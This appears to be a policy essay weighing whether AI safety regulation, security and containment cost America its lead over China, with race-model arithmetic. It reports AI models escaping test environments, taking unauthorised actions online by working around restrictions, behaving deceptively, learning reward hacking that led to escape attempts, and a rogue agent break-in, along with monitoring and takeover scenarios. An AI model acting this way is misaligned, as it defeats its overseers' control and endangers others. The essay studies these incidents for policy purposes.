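Krishnan's second point is that regulation works like a ratchet. Sensible first rules create a regulatory apparatus that then expands, as he says happened in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander also expects activists to move on to larger demands, but he draws the opposite lesson from aviation. He argues that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so a cheap rule that halves the chance of one may spare the industry a much harsher rule later. The two views are compatible in that disasters cause much of the expansion. They conflict more over whether to adopt a modest rule today, and the answer depends on whether that rule would prevent a disaster at all.

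American AI law has moved in both directions. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to fully shut down a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, contains none of these requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York also softened its law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes penalties capped at $1 million per violation.

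Demands for safety rules have still grown. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Alexander had predicted that audits would be the next request, and was right within a year. Amodei's call for binding tests, with government power to block a model, already goes beyond anything in Alexander's second 1%. This growth is a fair reason to doubt that costs will stay at 2%, but a weak reason to reject a rule that costs 2% now, because legislators have shown that they can also remove requirements.

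Krishnan's third point is that small delays matter most under recursive self-improvement, when AI speeds up AI research, because the first country to reach superintelligence might win for good. In his decision tree, the outcome is "Disaster!" if AI improves itself, the race is close and the rules slow America meaningfully. If the first two conditions hold but the rules add only a small overhead, the overhead doesn't matter. If America has a durable advantage, even a six-month slowdown might be fine.

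The tree shows why this third point isn't enough by itself. Recursive self-improvement makes each lost day matter more, but we would still need to know how many days a rule takes. Krishnan gave little weight to AI improving itself without human help, and thought that most regulations then being proposed did not yet threaten to make America "the Brussels of AI". Amodei's account of the summer of 2026 makes the worrying branch of the tree harder to dismiss than it was when Krishnan drew it.

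Krishnan also doubts Alexander's view that China has accepted being a year or two behind on models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots faster. On that view, the rules to worry about are those on AI's users, such as Colorado's 2024 law, which makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI every year for discrimination. Krishnan answers that Beijing can change its strategy quickly and move huge sums when it does, and that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, says he believes in superintelligence. Krishnan's objection seems right. The 9.8 figure doesn't depend on China's strategy, but small losses on models are harder to dismiss if China is racing to build them after all.

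### What compliance has cost so far

Nobody has published an audited account of what SB 53 costs a frontier developer. The existing estimates are rough, but some come from people who think the rules are too burdensome, and those are useful as upper bounds.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several leading language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. He was criticising the bill as it stood in June 2025, when by his account it included regular outside audits. The models' answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Asking chatbots is not a reliable method, and Rinehart treats the wide spread as a sign of how uncertain the costs are. But even the top figure is little more than one person's working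 year. At $1,000 an hour, a very generous rate, that work would cost $2.8 million, or about a hundredth of 1% of a $25 billion training run.

Official estimates are lower still. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to involve at most 15 companies. Split among 15, that is about 333 hours each. Rinehart's earlier study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, reports that three industry groups called the estimate far too low, and that the head of a payments company thought the rule might cost a business up to $815,500 a year.

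Rinehart has good reason to distrust such official numbers. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Yet even a cost of $815,500 would have to be about 300 times larger to reach 1% of a $25 billion training run.

European figures sound more alarming. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The first dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can't describe frontier developers' costs. Paperwork that takes up 17% of a modest system's budget would be a tiny share of the budget for a model that costs billions.

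Companies were also already doing much of the required work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and Europe's Code of Practice, and it described some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law required. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that his bill would change little for most AI companies and would mainly stop them from dropping their safety plans under commercial pressure. This overlap keeps the added cost small, but it also limits the added safety, at least while companies keep up the practices by choice.

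### Audits and the price of waiting

The estimates are thinnest for audits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the costs to a company when outsiders check whether it follows its own safety policy. The company must pay the reviewers, and it also needs senior managers to negotiate the terms, employees to sit for interviews, and lawyers to monitor what the reviewers see. Homewood and colleagues expect these costs to be substantial but give no total. They suggest ways to limit them, such as having a single liaison deal with the reviewers.

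They treat delay as a separate choice. A company whose review finds a failure can continue anyway, or it can hold back certain actions until it has fixed a few key areas or until it complies everywhere. Two audits with the same fee can therefore have very different effects on the lead. An auditor who reports once a year while work continues hardly delays the country at all. If nobody may use a new model until the auditor approves it, the delay lasts for the whole audit plus the time it takes to fix what the auditor finds.

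The one outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face was very light. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Eighteen working days of outside labour is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but an inquiry this restricted provides limited assurance.

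Audits could become much deeper. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information and examine risk across the whole company, including internal deployment. The top two are not yet technically feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring between the periodic reviews, because a company can change its systems within days of an audit. Alexander's second 1% might cover the first level, but there is no basis yet for any figure for the higher levels.

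Goyal and colleagues give one reason to think companies could bargain over the cost of safety rules. In their experiments, extra queries and computing power helped auditors more than access to the model's inner layers when they were looking for unfair treatment of groups, but that access was decisive when they were trying to catch a developer who had swapped in false answers. A company that guards its secrets could therefore offer more computing power in place of access for some audits, but not all.

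The clearest evidence that safety work can take substantial time comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

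OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, the company said that its demand for stronger evidence of safety slows releases, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI also gave a figure for its new monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to training it). The 20% is a share of that inference, not of all the company's computing power, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of the total it monitors. If the overhead applied to all American AI compute, a tenfold advantage would fall to about 8.3-fold, a loss of one to two months on Alexander's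 conversion. Unlike a testing budget of $25 million, such an overhead grows with the computing power being monitored, so it doesn't become negligible as models get larger.

The two pauses together lasted nearly four weeks, several times the three to six days implied by Alexander's 2% estimate. This doesn't refute the estimate, because no disclosure law required the pauses and some of OpenAI's work continued. The pauses also may not have reduced America's lead, which depends on the fastest developer, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. A law that required the same pauses of every lab would slow the fastest developer too.

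Government can cause delay without charging a fee. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A cost estimate based on salaries and testing budgets would leave out this delay. It is the kind of friction Krishnan had in mind, although a slower release to customers need not slow the company's researchers.

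Alexander's reply works for the rules he wrote about. Duties to disclose, test and report add very little cost and almost no delay, even on critics' figures, so a race objection to SB 53 fails at its first premise. He allows that later rules might be strong enough "to substantially slow American AI", perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage, and that concern about China would then be a relevant reply to the case for safety. Proposals of that strength arrived sooner than he expected. A waiting period, for instance, would add almost nothing in fees but would delay a lab considerably.

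## The reply that security and containment help win the race

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would cost little. He also says it is too early to know whether they would slow America down relative to China at all, because some of them might speed it up. His example is a secure data centre, which stops a hostile AI from hacking its way out and also stops Chinese spies from hacking their way in.

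The example combines two claims that need different evidence. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing weights, methods or chips. Containment measures keep a model from acting beyond what its developer has authorised. In the formula for the lead, L − d + r, security raises r because a rival that can't copy something needs months to work it out. Containment at best lowers d, by preventing accidents that would delay the leader, and has no effect on the rival.

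A few measures help with both security and containment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company set its computing clusters that year to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder to steal model weights and for a model to reach the internet. But tracking smuggled chips and monitoring a model's behaviour are separate tasks, and doing one doesn't help with the other.

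### How a lead leaks

The theft of a model's weights is the worst leak because the thief gets a finished model without paying to train it. Methods are easier to steal because an employee can remember them or upload them to a personal cloud account. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China.

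A rival can distil an American developer's model without breaking into its systems, by opening accounts and collecting the model's answers to millions of requests. Chinese companies get around chip controls by using smuggled chips or by renting time on chips in data centres outside China.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier because they have access to American chips and models. It notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. American export law does not cover this, because it applies to the sale of a chip but not to its remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close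 the gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when the paper came out.

According to the paper, if Washington and its allies shut both channels, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. The paper put the lead in May 2026 at several months or more. In its more pessimistic scenario, Washington leaves the channels open and Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028.

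The paper bases this claim on computing power. According to one forecast it cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Labs with more chips can also run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which widens the gap. But the paper doesn't show how an 11-fold advantage in computing power leads to a lead of 12 to 24 months. The range fits Alexander's rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years, though that is also only an estimate.

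Anthropic has a financial stake in this question. It sells access to the models that Chinese labs distil, and it competes for customers with the cheaper models that result. The paper recommends that Washington tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, all of which would probably help Anthropic's sales. The estimate could still be right, but Anthropic's stake is a reason to treat it as tentative until someone without a financial interest reproduces it.

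People who care more about safety than about winning should also want to stop the leaks, according to the paper. When two countries are close in the race, companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to require them. A longer lead would relieve some of that pressure, which was the idea behind Amodei's 2025 plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety.

### How much copying there is

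Anthropic's reported figures for distillation rose quickly during 2026. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, writes that by September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, including 151 million from a campaign between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

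The US government went further than Anthropic. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory (2026) accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it made development much faster and cheaper. They said, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the value of the distilled data.

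The advisory gives its findings without the underlying evidence, and some of its dates are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

None of these disclosures describes a theft of weights. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI's account from 30 September, describes a campaign that began in early July. OpenAI says the operators extracted the model's private reasoning by manipulating their conversations with it, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. A lab could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value through its own product. To stop distillation, it has to watch its customers, share warnings with other labs,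 or release its best models later and to fewer people.

A safety rule can help with that last measure. Chinese labs need access to a model to distil it, so a rule that delays public release also delays copying. The developer loses sales, but its researchers can keep working with the model in-house.

### How much the copying matters

The main objection comes from Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), which argues that security can improve America's position only to the extent that Chinese progress comes from espionage or stolen weights. Krishnan thought this was "definitely" not the case at the time. The 2026 disclosures make him look overconfident, at least if distillation counts as copying, but his logic still holds. The figure of two hundred million exchanges measures how much the Chinese labs took, not how much it helped them, and EconoTimes' *U.S.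 Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, wants tougher action but is also careful on this point. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the exchange counts as allegations by the companies that supplied them. It compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, and warns that the scores don't show how much of the Chinese models' performance comes from China's own engineering and how much from distillation.

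The timing supports that warning. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. If the campaigns began in late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give, they can explain only the last few months of that narrowing. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025 while the campaigns were under way. Copying may have become more important since then, but Chinese labs also have talent of their own.

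*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, proposes measuring what proportion of any release by a non-American lab derives from the public capabilities of American models. It followed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading labs asked Washington to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The essay points to a tension in the usual objection to slowing down. If Chinese labs progress mainly by copying American models, slowing American models should slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty.

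Let s be the share of the rival's progress that depends on new American models. If a rule delays those models by d months, the rival loses roughly s × d months, and a lead of L months shrinks to L − (1 − s)d. With a six-month lead and a four-month delay, the lead falls to two months if none of the rival's progress depends on American models, but only to four months if half of it does.

This is a best case, because a follower can keep learning for a while from models that are already public. The rule also has to delay what Chinese labs can see. If it slowed research inside American labs but left the next few releases on schedule, the rival would not be affected at first. Still, copying helps a follower catch up far more than it helps it overtake, so a rival that relies heavily on copying is less likely to end up ahead.

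However, if America succeeds in cutting off distillation, s falls towards zero, and an American slowdown no longer slows China. Someone who wants both tight security and a unilateral slowdown can therefore argue that security will lengthen the lead and the slowdown will use some of it, but not that China will slow down too, since it can no longer copy American models.

*America First* admits that its argument is speculation, and the proposed measurement would be difficult. A clean test would involve training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, but only the Chinese lab has everything needed to do this. Outsiders could try a smaller version, using a published Chinese design and their own distilled data. Even a rough result would be useful, since both the benefit of security and the disadvantage of acting alone depend on s.

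### What strong security costs

In 2024 the research organisation RAND sorted defences for model weights into five levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Labs have changed a lot since then. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls, and that Mythos, its most powerful line of models, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

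Anthropic's account is the most detailed public evidence of how much other work a security effort can displace. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers temporarily left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

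Anthropic says how many people did this work but not how much it spent. If the 150 engineers spent three months on it and each cost $1 million a year, which is generous, the bill would be about $38 million, or 0.15% of the $25 billion training run in Alexander's estimate. But Anthropic probably lost more by taking those people off other research and products, and it doesn't say how far behind it fell.

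It took further steps in the autumn. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and the move of more than 100 additional technical staff, including some of the company's most senior research leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also put off training its next model partly to improve the protection of weights.

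Krishnan's complaint about friction applies most strongly to restricted clusters. Limiting who can open a model's files shuts out some people who have a good reason to open them. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this slows research. If the slowdown were 5%, or about 18 days a year, strict security would lengthen the lead only if it slowed the rival by more than that. This seems likely if the rival would otherwise steal a whole model, but doubtful if it learns mostly from public products.

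AI is making security flaws easier to find. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its own models did much of the searching. Amodei calls this number representative of what AI is finding across the industry, in an essay passage reproduced in *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026). The count is little evidence of how serious the flaws were, but it suggests that a company with strong commercial reasons to protect itself had left a lot of security work undone.

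### Whether labs protect themselves enough

Krishnan thought labs largely guarded their model weights without being required to, because the weights are worth billions. Voluntary commitments give his view some support. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies for severe risks, with information security among the measures. Anthropic also reassigned its engineers in April without a law requiring it.

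Yet a company has weaker reasons for security than its country does. After a theft, the company still has its model and most of its customers, though it loses some future sales. The country loses months of its lead, but because that lead mostly benefits others, the company has little reason to spend its own money protecting it.

Security also has a weakest-link problem. America's place in the race depends on its fastest lab, but a spy can target the least secure one. If three companies are within a few months of each other, two of them can spend heavily on security and a theft from the third will still erase most of the country's lead. A common minimum standard would deal with this problem, which no company can fix alone.

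Companies can also rewrite their own standards. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security commitments had to cover. SB 53, which Alexander calls the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books, wouldn't have prevented this change. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights but sets no minimum level of protection.

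The race objection may therefore support a binding security standard. Anyone who fears that China will take the lead has a reason to want one, provided it slows China more than it slows American labs. Measures against smuggling are even easier to defend, since most of the burden falls on chip companies and customs officials. Alexander says the Commerce Department bureau that polices chip smuggling had only about $50 million a year for the job, and that tags reporting a chip's location would help it. But these arguments don't support a rule that only makes labs wait, because delaying a new model's use in research doesn't make its weights harder to steal.

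### What failures of containment have cost

The case for containment is that accidents waste time. The summer and autumn of 2026 supplied several to learn from.

By Amodei's account, the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one well-placed executive's forecast, and the incident doesn't prove it. The disruption to OpenAI is better documented and includes the two training pauses, totalling nearly four weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that OpenAI built monitoring meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the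 alert in that time.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found that its own models had reached the open internet in four security tests, all built by the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic then paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

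*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, another disclosure published in October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not quantify what it lost by doing so, but some tests need the internet, so it presumably learned less about its models during the suspension.

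OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. During that time, Chinese labs also had one fewer new model to distil.

These episodes allow a rough test of the claim that containment saves more time than it takes. If an incident delays a lab by four weeks, a precaution that takes one week saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than 25 percentage points. Quick precautions such as sealed test environments and automatic alerts probably save time. A long delay before every new model probably doesn't, unless it prevents something much worse than the accidents so far.

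Prevention can also take weeks and still fail. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and fixed those before using them again. The incidents happened anyway. Anthropic suspects they would have been worse without this work, and one experiment offers some support. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment shows that careless training can produce a dangerous model, but it didn't measure how much time careful training saves.

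A harder problem for the time-saving argument is that an accident delays a lab only if the lab stops afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, but a developer that carried on after a minor break-in would have lost no time, and a Chinese lab could perhaps keep a break-in secret. Small accidents therefore give careful companies a reason to invest in containment, but give reckless ones hardly any. An accident on the scale Amodei fears would stop everyone, wherever it began, and would hurt people in countries that had no part in the race. Containment would then matter mainly because it prevents that damage, and only secondarily because of its effect on the lead.

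### What a rule would add

Events in 2026 show that developers will take costly containment steps without a law requiring them. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". In one case Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's own interests.

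But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". According to Parekh, Amodei describes Anthropic's latest steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A company that can end an experiment whenever it likes will be most tempted to do so when a competitor is gaining on it.

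Bessent argues that if AI companies are liable for the harm they cause, they will take care without a regulator. Liability works reasonably well for a break-in with an identifiable victim and modest damages, but badly for the disaster Amodei describes, because a company can't pay more than it has and victims would bear some of the loss. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

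A rule could require precautions before an accident and let outsiders check them, and it would bind the labs that have so far done least. If the fastest American lab already seals its test environments and monitors its agents, making the others do so would not reduce the country's lead. If the fastest lab doesn't take these precautions, the law would slow the country somewhat, but that lab's models could also do the most damage if they escaped.

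## The reply that leading the race is the wrong measure

Premise 4 of the race objection is that leading matters more than the risk a safety rule removes. Some critics accept that there is a race but think a country gains nothing by winning it if it then loses control of its AI. Others deny that there is a single race with a finish line, so they think first place is worth much less than the objection assumes. The worry about control is most serious if AI soon becomes overwhelmingly powerful, but in that case the doubts about a finish line are less convincing.

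### Weighing a catastrophe against a lost lead

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want America to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, usually assume that it would let its owner overpower any other country's military. If so, losing control of it would threaten the owner's survival too. Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and faster improvement leaves less time to work out how to control it.

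This shows that a catastrophe would be very bad, but not whether a particular rule is worth its cost. For that, let p be the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the rule brings about, and C the harm a catastrophe would do. Let q be the rise in the chance that the rival leads, and H the harm of a rival's lead. The rule is worth having if

p × C > q × H.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead to China by 5. The rule is worth having if a catastrophe would be more than 2.5 times as bad as a Chinese lead. Most people would say that human extinction would be far worse than that. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be just as bad as extinction should reject the rule.

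Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the objection holds. America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back. A government that considers domination by China as bad as extinction will go ahead. By the inequality, it should hold back only if it considers extinction more than twice as bad. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of a similar gamble, the small chance that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He said accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

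The simple inequality also omits the risk of accidents when a rival leads, which favours the objection. Amodei writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. Suppose that AI development led by China were 20 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than development led by an America without the rule. Raising the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 points would then add 1 point of catastrophe risk (5% of 20). The rule would cut the risk by only 1 point overall, and would be justified only if a catastrophe were more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead without one. If the difference were 40 points, the rule would not reduce the risk at all, so it would not be justified however bad a catastrophe might be.

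There is little evidence for such a difference. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese models lag behind American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to users who try to trick them into ignoring safeguards. That is evidence about products, not about whether a lab can control its strongest system. The break-in at Hugging Face also makes it hard to believe that American labs are 40 points safer.

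*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, a race in which everyone suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it, and only the winner gets a large prize. The loss from catastrophe then enters every racer's calculation and cancels out, so even the threat of extinction deters nobody. In the inequality, p is zero because one racer's restraint doesn't make the world safer. A unilateral rule therefore has to reduce the danger itself, since fear alone may not hold the rival back.

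### How close competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

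A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the runner-up would find it worth the risk to take less care and overtake it. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A leader only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. These percentages illustrate how a closer race makes the winner less careful, as more enmity also would, but they are not forecasts.

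Information about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows how capable anyone is, and 67% if everybody knows. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model a law that binds only the leader, but their arithmetic extends to one. Suppose a law forces the leader to take full precautions, and the runner-up knows this. With enmity still at 0.5, the results depend on how close the race is:

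| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster without the law | Chance of disaster with the law | Value to the leader without the law | Value to the leader with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the close race, the runner-up can now win with a safety level just under 0.9, so the leader loses but is better off even by its own values. In the other race, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just under 0.6 to win. The runner-up gains by doing so, but the leader is worse off and the chance of disaster doubles. If enmity is at its maximum, the leader is worse off in both races, because it sees no value in a rival's safe success.

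This result depends on a runner-up that understands the danger and takes as much care as it can while still winning. A reckless rival, or one that doesn't know the leader has slowed down, would take less care.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a stronger case for a leader to act alone. In their model, each of two countries either pauses or races, and a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They let a catastrophe be worse than any defeat. When the winner takes everything and the better-placed country is very likely to win, their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be before a country should pause while its rival races:

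- If the countries are evenly matched, a catastrophe must be about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- If the country would have a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it must be about as bad as a safe victory is good.
- If the country would have only a 10% chance, it must be about 17 times as bad.

A leader can therefore have good reason to pause while a laggard keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and safety does act as a handicap in it. A large lead makes a unilateral pause easier to justify here, although it made full precautions backfire in the extended Armstrong example. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues don't let the laggard gain speed by becoming ever more reckless. How much speed a real rival could gain that way matters as much as the size of the lead.

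### Whether there is one race to win

Other critics think the word "race" misdescribes the contest. Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race ended with a Moon landing, but no achievement in AI would oblige the other side to stop. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. Politicians who talk of winning rarely say they want any of these.

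Arbel and Tokson also think AI knowledge leaks too easily for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They consider an American lead in AI worth having, but want lawmakers to weigh it against safety as they would a lead in cars or medicines.

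Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues similarly that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. This weakens premise 4, because a rival's lead would presumably be temporary too, but it strengthens premise 3, because a short lead is easier to lose. Abiri's argument holds unless the rival can do something irreversible while it leads.

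China may also be trying to win a different race, as Scott Alexander believes. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Chan describes China's AI industry as running "several different AI races". Its labs try to get more out of each chip, and they give models away to win users. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. The state also backs robotics, and one Chinese company, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

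If adoption is the main contest, a rule on frontier training sets America back less than the objection suggests. Delaying a new model by three months doesn't stop a hospital or factory from using the current one. Bauschard, who agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, wants anyone who fears a Chinese lead to name the specific ability that would change what China could do to America. An advantage in attacking computer networks might qualify, but a slightly higher benchmark score would not.

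China's priorities could change, though, as Krishnan argued. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency partly to American chip controls and a shortage of capital, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start.

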